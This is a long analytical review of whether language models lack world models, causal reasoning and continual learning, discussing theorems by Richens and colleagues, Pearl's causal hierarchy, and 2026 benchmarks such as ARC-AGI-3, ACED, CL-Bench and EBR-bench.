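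This result comes from an inductive bias probe, which tests what a network assumes when it has little data. Networks that did better on the probe also adapted better to new tasks that depend on the same underlying world, so the deficit affects performance in practice. The network had still learned a kind of transition model, which was accurate for orbits like those in its training data, but it lacked the compact law that would have carried over to other questions.

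A theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, approaches the matter from the side of competence. The authors, who work at Google DeepMind, asked whether an agent could be good at a wide range of goals without having learned how its environment works. Their answer is no, under these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see the current state in full.
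- The rules of the environment don't change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent can pursue goals made of up to n steps in sequence, including either-or goals, where achieving one of two alternatives is enough.
- For each such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

The proof shows how to extract the transition model by watching what the agent chooses. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens with some unknown probability p each time the robot pushes it. A tester offers an either-or goal: in 50 pushes, get the door open more than k times, or get it open at most k times. A competent agent goes for the alternative that is more likely to succeed, and its choice of action gives this away. As the tester raises k, the agent switches sides when k/50 is close to p. The tester never looks inside the agent and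 never asks it for a probability. The resulting estimate satisfies

error ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With p = 0.5, an ideal agent (δ = 0) and goals of 51 steps, the error is at most 0.10. If the agent is only half as successful as the ideal one, the limit rises to 0.14. With 5,001 steps and an ideal agent, the limit falls to 0.01. Long goals therefore require an accurate model even if the agent often fails. Rare events are an exception. For p = 0.01 and 51 steps, the limit is 0.02, which is twice the probability, so the agent could know nothing about that event.

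The authors also proved that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a transition model. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they tested agents that broke the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't observe their whole environment.

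The theorem shows that the agent's behavior contains the information, but not that the agent plans with it or has anything like an internal map. It also covers only the environment in which the agent is competent, so an agent that excels at software tasks need not have a model of kitchens.

The theorem helps both sides of the missing-ingredient argument. It supports LeCun's view that general competence requires a transition model, and the paper argues that it strengthens the case for building one in explicitly. But the result holds for any architecture and any training method, so if ordinary training makes an agent good at long and varied goals, it will also have given the agent a transition model. A critic who accepts that an agent has such competence therefore can't predict that it will fail for lack of a world model. The remaining question is how competent the agents are, which researchers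 can test directly.

Some researchers are trying to fill this gap by training LLMs in world modeling. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which calls world modeling a crucial missing piece for general agents, trains a language model to predict how text-based environments will respond to an agent's actions.

### Scene generators

World Labs released *Atlas* (2026) in September. It can generate up to a minute of high-resolution video while the user controls the camera, and rebuild a real scene in 3D from one to several dozen photographs. AI systems have this ability, even if an LLM alone does not.

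We learn little from it about the other three. Moving a camera changes the view but not the scene, so a system can simulate camera movement very well without predicting what would happen if someone pushed the furniture over. The finding that prediction, more than image reconstruction, makes a video model's representations useful for action supports the same conclusion. World Labs does expect Atlas to help robots by simulating real places. It hardly matters for most office work whether an AI can generate a convincing room.

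### Marcus and the symbolic record

Marcus told Hoffmann, in an interview for Communications of the ACM, that LLMs are extremely good at approximating how humans use language. His criticism is that this is different from keeping an explicit record of who and what exists and how they are related. Without a record in which it can correct a single entry and draw on it later, a system may contradict itself within a page. In a December 2025 interview with Marketplace, he still treated LLMs and world models as different kinds of thing, and thought that world models were key to AGI.

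Earlier in 2026 there was good evidence for his side. ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 hand-made games without instructions, each solved by at least two people with no special training. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the most common failure as "true local effect, false world model." In one game, Opus noticed by its fourth move that one button rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never made a plan to rotate the container and then pour. In another game, it won the first level in 37 moves with a wrong theory of what clicking did, then got stuck on the second level, where the theory no longer worked.

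This changed in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra earned its score of 63% in a setup where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It invented a shorthand for them. One note gave the level, the rotation of a hub and the lengths of several moving parts, and others listed the coordinates of each control or an ordered series of moves. The near-perfect score came from a setup that also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves, where Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. Before launching the test, ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure.

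When Astra could also run code, it wrote separate programs for a maze game's walls, combat and moving patrols, and another that compared its predictions with what happened. Notes on where things are and what they do are a symbolic record in Marcus's sense. A program that predicts the next position, and that the model checks against the game, is a transition model in LeCun's sense. The model built both by itself, outside its weights, for games it had never seen. The ability isn't absent in these two senses, so anyone who still holds the lack premise for them has to say that the ability is weak or unreliable outside such settings.

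Marcus now expects Astra to do best where a program can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also complains that nobody outside OpenAI knows much about how it works. ARC Prize itself points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of life. In an office, facts change without anyone noticing, and other people act on their own plans.

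Marcus has at least agreed to a test, a bet about ten tasks that he made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet done any of them.

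## Causal reasoning

A transition model predicts what follows from an action, so a system with one already represents some causal relationships. Judea Pearl sorts questions about the world into three levels, his "ladder of causation". In criticizing machine learning, he has argued specifically that a system that only fits patterns in data can answer only questions on the first level.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

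*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines the levels with a structural causal model. This is a list of rules that each determine one variable's value from other variables and hidden outside factors.

- *Seeing* is P(y | x), the probability of y among the cases where x happens to hold. An example is how likely a disease is, given a symptom.
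- *Doing* is P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if someone forces x to hold. To calculate it, replace the rule for X with the constant x and leave every other rule alone. Drug trials and companies' A/B tests measure this.
- *Imagining* is P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that y would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ happened in fact. Someone who took an aspirin and lost a headache may wonder whether it would have gone anyway.

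Two small models show why the first two levels differ. In model A, X is a fair coin and Y copies X. In model B, a hidden fair coin sets both. Under either model, someone who only watches sees two zeros half the time and two ones the other half, so P(Y = 0 | X = 0) = 1 in both. If someone forces X to 0, Y is always 0 in A, but in B it still follows the hidden coin and is 0 only half the time. More watching therefore can't separate the models, but if someone forces X to 0 and Y comes up 1, A is false. The models also differ in what would have happened otherwise. If both variables came up 1, then had X been 0, Y would have been 0 in A and still 1 in B.

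Confusing the levels can reverse a decision. In a made-up example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of patients who took a drug survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't. But doctors gave the drug mostly to people with a symptom that appears only in patients with natural resistance to the disease. 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, and 40% would if nobody did. Of the untreated patients who died, the drug would have saved about 2%.

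### From the theorem to language models

The coins illustrate the causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues proved. For almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of one level leaves some questions on the next level open. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Neither more data of the same kind nor more computing power would answer the open questions.

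The theorem applies to people as well as machines, but only when they assume nothing about how the data arose. Bareinboim and colleagues warn that it does not make causal inference impossible in general. For example, if you knew that X came first and that no hidden factor affected both variables, you could rule out model B without an experiment.

Pearl (2018) listed seven tasks "beyond reach of associational learning systems". His argument is strong for a network trained on hospital records or pixels, but much weaker for LLMs, because their training data include reports of experiments. An article about a drug trial contains an estimate of P(y | do(x)), so a model that has learned to predict such articles has learned from information about interventions, the second level of Pearl's causal hierarchy.

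In an interview with Mackenzie (2023), *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Pearl conceded that AI was no longer restricted to the first level, because text can contain information from the two levels above. He had tried ChatGPT on a puzzle about a firing squad, in which a shot from either of two riflemen is enough to kill the prisoner. After some prompting, it explained that the prisoner would have died even if one of them had not fired, an answer Pearl graded A+. He still denied that it had a causal model, and predicted that it would need prompting from scratch for a problem with the same structure about inoculations.

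In a later podcast interview, The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*, Pearl proposed testing whether a system can work as an automated scientist when given raw data and some experiments to run. He thought an LLM couldn't do this without the articles on the internet. But he saw no obstacle to reaching AGI by combining LLMs with a calculus of interventions and counterfactuals. So Pearl accepts the premise that LLMs lack a necessary ability. He doesn't accept the premise that the ability can't be added soon, unless he thinks the combination would take decades.

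An LLM agent can also move up the ladder by acting. If it can run a program or change a setting, it can set X to 0 and observe Y, so the theorem about passive data no longer applies to it. But Pearl placed reinforcement learning only at "level one and three-fourths", because a system that has learned the effects of moves A and B by trying each one can't infer the effect of doing both without a causal model.

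### Causal parrots

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, accept that training on text offers a way around the theorem but argue that LLMs merely repeat the causal claims they find there. A scientist can infer from measurements in many cities and mountain ranges that air gets colder with altitude, but on their account an LLM only learns this from text that says so, such as a Wikipedia article. They argue that LLMs pick up correlations between sentences that state causal claims, true or false, which would explain why the models are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The paper's experiments favored this view, and the researchers rated the models of the time as weak even at repeating causal claims.

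This argument has a gap if it is about usefulness. By the paper's own definition, a model counts as causal with respect to a question if it answers with the right second-level fact, wherever it got that fact. Most people also learned about altitude from a book, and pharmacists rely on trials they didn't run. The parrot hypothesis matters most where nobody has written the answer down. It predicts that LLMs should fail when the variables have meaningless names and the facts are new.

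Early benchmarks could rarely test this ability. Kıcıman and colleagues reported in 2023 that LLMs had reached the best accuracy yet on causal reasoning benchmarks. But Richens and Everitt note in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that researchers disputed whether the models were really reasoning causally. Zhang, Bauer and colleagues judged in *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models* (2023) that LLMs could answer questions from existing causal knowledge but could not yet discover new knowledge satisfactorily.

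LLMs also did badly on other early tests. According to the survey *Large Language Models and Causal Inference in Collaboration* (2024), ChatGPT did worse than a fine-tuned BERT, a much older language model, at telling causation from correlation. In *C²P*, Bagheri and Alinejad (2024) described LLMs' performance in recent studies as near-random, then raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on a synthetic test by more than 30% with a prompt that led it through a causal analysis. Some of the deficit therefore came from how the models were prompted. CLadder and Corr2Cause, well-known benchmarks from 2023, test concepts such as intervention and confounding. As Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACED*, benchmarks of this kind usually provide the evidence as text, a graph or a fixed dataset, so the model never has to decide what evidence to gather.

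### Experiments that memory can't answer

Several benchmarks from 2026 come close to Pearl's test. The least favorable to LLMs, *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026), tests whether agents can work out which variables in a simulated system affect which others. The score combines how many of the agent's proposed links were right with how many of the true links it found. A classical algorithm scored 42.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%, slightly below random graphs. These were not the strongest models of 2026, and Deb and colleagues present the numbers as a calibration of the benchmark.

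*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives every variable a random string for a name, so the agent can't rely on remembered facts about what causes what. The agent has a budget for observations and experiments, and must name the direct causes of an outcome and estimate their effects. In an experiment, it sets some variables to one set of values for half of a sample and to a different set for the other half. If it sets only one variable and lets the rest respond, it measures that variable's total effect, including any effect that passes through other variables. To measure the direct effect, it has to hold the others fixed.

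GPT-6 Astra was one of six models tested on the same 15 cases, and it named exactly the right causes in all of them. Fifteen cases is a small sample, and a model with a true success rate of 85% would get a perfect score about one time in eleven. But recitation can't explain the result, so the parrot hypothesis is false at least for this model and this kind of problem.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the weaker models, found the right causes in 14 of 15 cases when Liu and colleagues gave it data from properly controlled experiments, but in 9 when the experiments were uncontrolled. When it had to design the experiments itself, a budget 125 times larger raised its success rate from 17% to 78%, yet it still almost never held the other variables fixed. Across the whole benchmark, 94.5% of errors came from agents drawing conclusions before they had collected enough evidence.

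Given a written five-step procedure, three models ran controlled experiments, which they had never done unprompted, and solved 87%, 73% and 40% of the cases. Liu and colleagues conclude that a prompt can produce the behavior but not the capability, which is right about the models alone. But a simple statistical routine, which screens the variables and then runs one controlled test on each, succeeded in 299 of 300 trials at the standard budget. An agent that writes code could run the same routine, so scaffolding can probably supply the capability missing here. The simulated worlds are simple, however, with linear effects and no hidden variables.

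ACED-Repair, the main part of Chen and colleagues' benchmark, is harder and more closely resembles a real job. The output of a greenhouse, a data center or some other system has dropped, and the agent has 15 experiments to find a fix among about 25 controls. The names are realistic, but the researchers assigned the causal roles at random, so background knowledge doesn't reveal them. Each world contains a difficulty, such as a control that raises the reported output but not the real one.

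Astra recommended a working fix in 53% of worlds, and in 43% it also explained the cause correctly. GPT-6.1 Sol did both in 32% of worlds and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%, while every open-weight model stayed below 4%. A script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them found a working fix in 51%. Where two independent causes had reduced the output, or a treatment helped one subgroup and harmed another, no model fixed more than 6% of worlds, and the script didn't solve these worlds either. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with scripts but not with people, so it isn't clear how an experienced engineer would do with 15 tries.

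By the earlier definitions of "lacks", the ability is present but unreliable, and it is weak on problems with several causes. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 43%, 22% and 31% in three runs on the same worlds. Part of the trouble was note-keeping, because the agents saw only the latest result and their own notes. When they could see the full history, Astra's score rose to 56%, from 41% in its first run.

"Causal reasoning" also covers more than one ability. A companion test asks specific causal questions, so the agent doesn't have to work out what to investigate. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 96% of the simpler ones right, though it almost never repaired a system. Astra, the best at repairs, got 62% with the same agent design. A critic who says that LLMs lack causal reasoning therefore needs to specify which ability they lack. Researchers know least about the third level. The survey *Contextual Causality with Large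 Language Models* (2026) reports that a shortage of benchmarks limits work on both interventions and counterfactuals.

### Why an adaptable agent must have a causal model

An agent in the two-coin example can take either a sure 60 cents or a bet that pays a dollar if Y is 0. Someone forces X to 0 and tells the agent. In model A the bet is certain to win, but in model B it is worth 50 cents on average, so the agent should take the 60 cents. To choose well in either case, the agent has to know which model is correct, and an observer can infer that knowledge from its choice.

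Richens and Everitt proved a general version. If an agent's expected payoff stays within δ of the best possible after every change of a certain kind to its environment, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that bears on its payoff. The error in that model is zero at δ = 0 and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. In the proof, an observer applies one change with probability q and another with probability 1 − q, and finds the value of q at which the best decision switches. The observer can work out the causal graph and its probabilities from these switching points. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to choose nearly optimal actions after such changes.

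The assumptions are demanding. The changes include forcing or shifting the value of any variable, even one the agent can't observe. The agent knows what has changed and gets no retraining. The best decision has to depend on how the environment works, and the result excludes some finely tuned environments. Richens and Everitt also assumed that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, which isn't true of most jobs. Ceriscioli and Mohan later proved a version without that restriction in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025).

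No benchmark can test an agent against every possible change, so nobody can use the theorem to certify that a particular LLM has a full causal model. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that handles fewer changes would reveal only part of a causal model. The theorem does support Pearl's claim that robust adaptation requires causal knowledge. But like the world-model theorem of Richens and colleagues, it gives no reason to think that neural networks can't acquire that knowledge. They still can't learn it from data that fit more than one causal structure, as the hierarchy theorem shows.

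### Which work needs which level

A lot of paid work needs only good prediction. Transcribing speech, sorting invoices and forecasting next week's electricity demand depend on correlations, as long as the forecaster isn't changing the system. Prediction can be very valuable by itself. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein system, predicts how proteins fold, although Richens and Everitt cite a finding that it did not improve understanding of the underlying chemistry.

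The third level covers questions about particular events, such as whether a faulty brake caused a crash or whether a patient would have lived with earlier treatment. Courts, insurers and accident investigators deal with such questions, but they can't rerun the past to test their answers. In software, however, a programmer can often restore a program's earlier state, change one line and run it again with everything else the same, which answers the counterfactual question directly. This may be one reason AI agents do so well at programming.

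Choosing an action is a second-level problem. If a shop cuts prices in slow months, its records will show low prices alongside low sales, and a system that only fitted those records might advise it to charge more. Pricing, medical treatment, advertising, most management decisions and experimental science have this form, though mathematics, where AI has had its most famous successes, does not. But an AI doesn't have to infer causes from passive records to do this work, since the answer is often already published or the firm can run a trial.

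The necessity premise is therefore plausible for the modest ability to choose a sensible experiment and read the result correctly. It is much less plausible for the ability to discover causes from raw data without drawing on what others have written, which few human workers can do. People also struggle to identify causes where experiments are slow, costly or unethical, as with interest rates or the long-term effects of a drug. A critic's best current example is the common case of a factory or computer system failing for two reasons at once, which even the best agents in ACED-Repair could hardly ever fix.

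## Continual learning

An engineer who has repaired ten broken factories usually does better with the eleventh. An LLM agent that has repaired ten has the same weights as before the first, so it can improve only if something outside the weights has kept a record. Critics have this in mind when they say that AI lacks continual learning, which *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. The definition covers three abilities of very unequal difficulty:

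- *Fact memory* means keeping a piece of information, such as a client's name or the reason for last Tuesday's decision.
- *Job adaptation* means getting better at one job in one place. A video editor, for example, learns over several months which digressions the host wants to keep.
- *Skill acquisition* means building an ability that the system did not have in any form, as a teenager does who spends 20 years becoming an expert. In a neural network this normally requires new weights.

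Deployed systems already have fact memory. ChatGPT and Claude save notes about a user in a database and load them into the context window when the next conversation starts. These systems acquire almost no new skills after release, apart from batch updates like Cursor's. The current dispute is mostly about job adaptation, and the evidence on it changed considerably during 2026.

### Why a network forgets

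Neural networks often lose some of what they have learned when they learn something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model with only two weights, a and b, can show this. It takes two inputs, x and y, and outputs a·x + b·y. Both weights start at 0.

1. Task A consists of the inputs x = 1 and y = 1, and the right answer is 2. Training raises both weights equally until a = 1 and b = 1, and the model gets task A right.
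2. Task B consists of x = 1 and y = 0, and the right answer is 3. The model answers 1. Because y is 0, b has no influence on the answer, so training changes only a, which rises to 3.
3. The model now gets task B right. But if someone gives it task A again, it answers 3 + 1 = 4.

The weights a = 3 and b = −1 would have solved both tasks. Training on B alone didn't find them, because no example of A contributed to the penalty. Training finds them if the developer mixes examples of A back in.

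Each of an LLM's billions of weights contributes to many abilities, so the same thing happens on a larger scale. Researchers first saw the effect in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and there is some evidence that larger LLMs forget more, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer. People also forget, but gradually, apparently because the hippocampus quickly stores new memories in groups of neurons that hardly overlap, while the neocortex changes slowly.

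Developers also have a reason to keep a model's weights frozen. If a chatbot learned from every conversation, malicious users could teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning ones would probably wear away its original training.

### Substitutes

Companies use several methods to get some of the benefits of learning without changing the main weights for each user.

| Method | Where the new information goes | Main weakness |
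|---|---|---|
| Longer context window | The text that the model takes in with every request | Uses a lot of memory, and recall can get worse as the text grows |
| Retrieval | A database, from which software fetches relevant passages | The search may miss the passage that matters |
| Notes and summaries | Files that the model or its scaffolding writes | Anything the notes leave out is gone |
| Add-on weight layers | A small set of new weights on top of the frozen ones | Works only for small changes |
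| Periodic retraining | The main weights | Slow and expensive, and every user gets the same result |

The usual add-on method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The developer freezes the original model and trains only the added layers, so the old knowledge stays intact. An add-on takes up about as much storage as a short phone video. Google lets business customers adjust its Gemini models this way. Transformer compares LoRA to sticking notes into a cookbook, which can improve the recipes but won't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

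*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* likens LLMs to patients who cannot form new memories and rely on diaries. The comparison fits, although an LLM can keep a very long diary and reread all of it in seconds. Some developers now train models to manage their own diaries. With a method called Context-Folding, an agent branches off to do a subtask and then keeps only a short summary of the result, so it needs about a tenth as much active context.

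### What Patel's editors learn

In a June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel argued that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements with practice, more than because of their raw intelligence. He compared teaching an LLM to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next student based on what went wrong. No instructions would ever be good enough for a student to play Charlie Parker just by reading them, he argued, yet users had no other way to teach an LLM.

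He conceded that models do learn within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its first suggestions were bad, but after he rewrote a paragraph and showed it the result, its suggestions for the next paragraph were good. By the next session it had lost what it had learned about his style. Summaries of earlier sessions helped less than he hoped. Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement that had taken hard work, because the summary didn't include the reason for it.

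In December 2025 Patel added an example from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. Part of the biologist's work was to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher answered that image classification was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel argued that nobody would pay to build a training program for the way one lab prepares its slides, then another for the lab's next small task. Workers, he said, do a hundred such tasks a day without a special training run for each. He concluded that firms had been slow to adopt AI because it could not learn tasks this way.

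He also cited the practice environments that AI companies buy as evidence for his view. He considered the reply that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it again. He accepted this for using a browser, but thought most jobs depend heavily on skills specific to one company.

The macrophage example shows that training a model for each task would be too expensive. It doesn't show that a model would fail if the biologist put a few labeled slides into its context window, and Patel didn't report trying this. Greenblatt thought that ordinary fine-tuning (a little further training on examples) with some reinforcement learning would probably solve the podcast tasks, and that companies hadn't made this into an easy product. If so, part of the problem Patel noticed was that nobody had elicited the ability.

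Greenblatt also disputed that human learning is different in kind. He thought people mostly notice when something went well or badly and adjust, which resembles reinforcement learning. AI systems judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each attempt, but he regarded both as differences of degree, and both abilities were improving. Patel also expected gradual progress. In December he thought that AI companies would release something called continual learning within a year, and that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years.

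### Amodei's answer

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave the main reply in February 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel asked when an AI would be as good as a video editor with six months' experience in the job. Amodei said that an AI with full control of a computer could study the earlier interviews and the history of edits, read what viewers had written, and ask Patel and his staff questions. He thought the main obstacle was that models didn't use computers reliably enough. He also said that users of Claude Code rarely complained that the model lacked a year's experience at their company.

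Patel replied that programming is a special case, because the codebase is a memory that exists outside anyone's head. Amodei answered that this supported his view, because a new engineer may need six months to understand a codebase, and the model had done it by reading the code into its context.

The disagreement therefore depends on how much of what workers learn is recorded in a form that a model can read. In software most of it is, so Amodei's point is strong there. A video editor's raw footage and finished episodes are also a record, but they don't include the reasons for each cut. Written records wouldn't help much with a skill like playing the saxophone, but in many jobs firms could write down more of what they do. This would be tedious but wouldn't require a research breakthrough.

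Amodei thought that broad knowledge from training, together with in-context learning, might be enough for what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center", and he was confident that they were enough to bring in trillions of dollars in revenue. He also saw a good chance that companies would solve continual learning within a year or two. For the video editor, he guessed one to three years, at roughly even odds. He runs a company that sells these systems, and most of his evidence came from inside it. Patel countered with a 2025 study in which experienced developers, working on code they knew well, felt faster with AI but got about 20% less done.

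Amodei described a million tokens as days or weeks of human reading. Patel objected that context windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens with GPT-3 to 128,000 with GPT-4 Turbo in 2023, but had not grown much since. He added that users notice models getting worse as the text gets longer. Amodei called this an engineering problem. The system has to hold intermediate results for every token in fast memory, and a model trained on short texts will do worse on long ones.

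Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, estimated how much context a job would need. If a worker takes in 30,000 tokens of relevant text a day, a context window of one million tokens holds 33 days of work, and 15 million tokens hold 500 days, long enough for a new worker to learn the job well. Nesov pointed out that the fast memory in one large AI computer had grown from about 1 terabyte to 14 terabytes, and that machines with 147 terabytes should arrive around 2028. His estimate works only for jobs that consist mostly of text. Others replied that models could use only a few hundred thousand tokens well, whatever the advertised limit. Nesov answered that a worker needs the skill a book taught, not its exact words. That is right, but his estimate shows only that the records would fit. Whether having them would make the model better at the job is an empirical question.

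Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI is more dismissive of the problem. Transformer quotes him calling continual learning an "algorithmic nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle that distracts clever people. He expects further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

### Byrnes on learning to learn

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks no context window will be long enough for a model to acquire skills in it. One of his standard examples of real continual learning is AlphaZero, which started from random weights and became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself, building each stage of its skill on the one before. Byrnes says no system of notes would let a 15-year-old perform like someone with 20 years in a field, and no context could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

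His main argument is against a particular hope. LLMs learn to imitate text by people, and people learn continually, so perhaps an LLM can pick up the ability to learn by imitation. Byrnes tests the idea on a simple case:

1. A program learns an Atari game from scratch. After each stretch of play it adjusts its weights, and over millions of adjustments it becomes an expert.
2. Researchers record the whole process and train a transformer to predict the program's next move at every stage.
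3. They freeze the transformer's weights and ask it to carry on as the program would.

A transformer trained on the output of a learning program may imitate a beginner or an expert very well. But to keep improving as the program does, it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes while its own weights stay the same. An ideal predictor that could consider every possible algorithm would find the learning program behind the data, but a real transformer can only learn the closest approximation that fits into its own fixed computation. Getting the result of those millions of steps requires running the learning algorithm itself rather than imitating it.

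Critics objected that an LLM doesn't have to do everything in one computation. It can write down an insight and use the text later, and reinforcement learning can reward it for writing useful explanations to itself. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which an LLM is trained only on texts from before linear algebra existed and then given a linear algebra textbook in its context window. He predicts that it could not build on the subject, because it processes the textbook with the same weights for every token it produces, and those weights encode no meaning for "matrix" or "eigenvector". Within one computation, each layer can build only on the layers before it, and there may be too few layers to get from matrices to eigenvectors. The critics thought that a good enough explanation, written by the model for its own use, might shorten the path. Nobody has run the experiment, so the question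 is open.

Even if Byrnes is right, his argument rules out only one route to transformative AI. He expects that sooner or later someone will write a program that really does keep updating a model's weights, and he explicitly doesn't conclude that LLMs can't become superintelligent. He also thinks that a person who had read two billion lines of code could do day-long programming tasks without learning anything new. So on his account, a system can do a lot of valuable work without continual learning if its training already covered the concepts the work requires.

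### CL-Bench

If Amodei and Lambert are right, a model should get better at a job as its context fills up with experience. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 301 tasks in six series. Agents fixed bugs in one codebase, answered questions about a database, tracked radio transmitters, forecast furniture sales, estimated patients' survival from a run of medical studies, and played poker against an opponent with fixed weaknesses. The tasks in a series share a hidden pattern that no model could know from its training. Two or three experts in the field checked that each series was realistic and that experience should help.

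In the database series, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. The tables have cryptic names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of these queries that it leaves unused. An agent that has worked out the conventions needs far fewer queries. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so part of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

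A strong model could score well without learning anything. The researchers therefore ran each system in two ways, once with its memory intact and once with a reset after every task, and compared the average scores:

gain = (score with memory − score with resets) / (maximum score − score with resets)

A system that scores 0.40 with resets and 0.55 with memory, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 0.15/0.60, or 25% of the possible improvement.

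| How the system remembers | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30 |
| Claude Code, with automatic summaries | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $39 |
| Mem0, which saves and retrieves short memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18 |
| Whole history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18 |
| The model's own notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $32 |
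| ACE, which keeps a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $63 |
| The model's own notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning beats dedicated memory systems. Their results clearly support this for ACE and for GPT-5.4's notepad. But Mem0 tied with in-context learning on gain when both used GPT-5.4, and in November 2026 it led 22.4% to 18.9% on the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*. The margins of error are wide, so the safer conclusion is that no memory system clearly did better than keeping the whole history.

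The best system, Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history, learned a lot in sales forecasting and radio monitoring but almost nothing in the codebase, the medical studies or poker. Misleading correlations in the medical data seem to have fooled every system, which fits the results of causal benchmarks. The agents also tended to keep early wrong beliefs after feedback contradicted them. Some, including GPT-5.4 with its whole history, adapted within one phase of a series but carried almost nothing useful into the next.

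So in mid-2026 AI systems had some ability to adapt to a job, but it was weak. It is unknown how weak this is by human standards, because the benchmark has no published human scores yet and the theoretical maximum may be out of reach for anyone. The longest series takes far less time than six months in a job. The benchmark includes no method that changes a model's weights. In late November, the leaderboard still listed only the twelve systems that the paper had tested, none of which used a model released that autumn.

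### EBR-bench

The research group Epoch AI has tested newer models and people on a single task. Its benchmark, EBR-bench, uses *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure card-based board game. The part of the game that Epoch AI uses takes an experienced person two to four hours, and a player can achieve up to 21 objectives in it. A model plays it ten or more times and may keep notes. Only the last plays count, so the model can experiment in the earlier ones.

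The first results appeared in July 2026, in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*. Over 30 plays, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement and stayed far below an expert who had achieved 20 objectives. They made the same tactical mistake throughout, losing too many cards from their decks to enemy attacks. The day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to attacks and random play loses 3.5, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1. The models also tried few different decks, although the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. A guide with an experienced player's advice raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives. Epoch AI acknowledged that better elicitation might change the results.

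An outside auditor, Generality Labs, examined the benchmark at the end of July. It praised the game but judged that Epoch AI was under-eliciting the models' ability to learn. It found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with anecdotes. It recommended making agents reorganize their notes regularly, warning them before the software condensed their context, and giving them many more plays. In *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Epoch AI explains that it declined most of these changes because it wants to know whether a model manages its own notes well without help. That is reasonable to measure, but a low score can't show that a model lacks the ability to learn, because the model might do better with more scaffolding.

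Epoch AI also collected human scores between mid-July and mid-August. It recruited 15 people through the creators' contacts and paid them $30 an hour, plus bonuses for high scores. The players used nearly the same text interface as the models. Two dropped out early, and the best of the remaining 13 achieved all 21 objectives. The sample was small and unusual, as the players were acquaintances of the researchers and some had previous experience of the game, but few AI benchmarks have any human learners to compare with.

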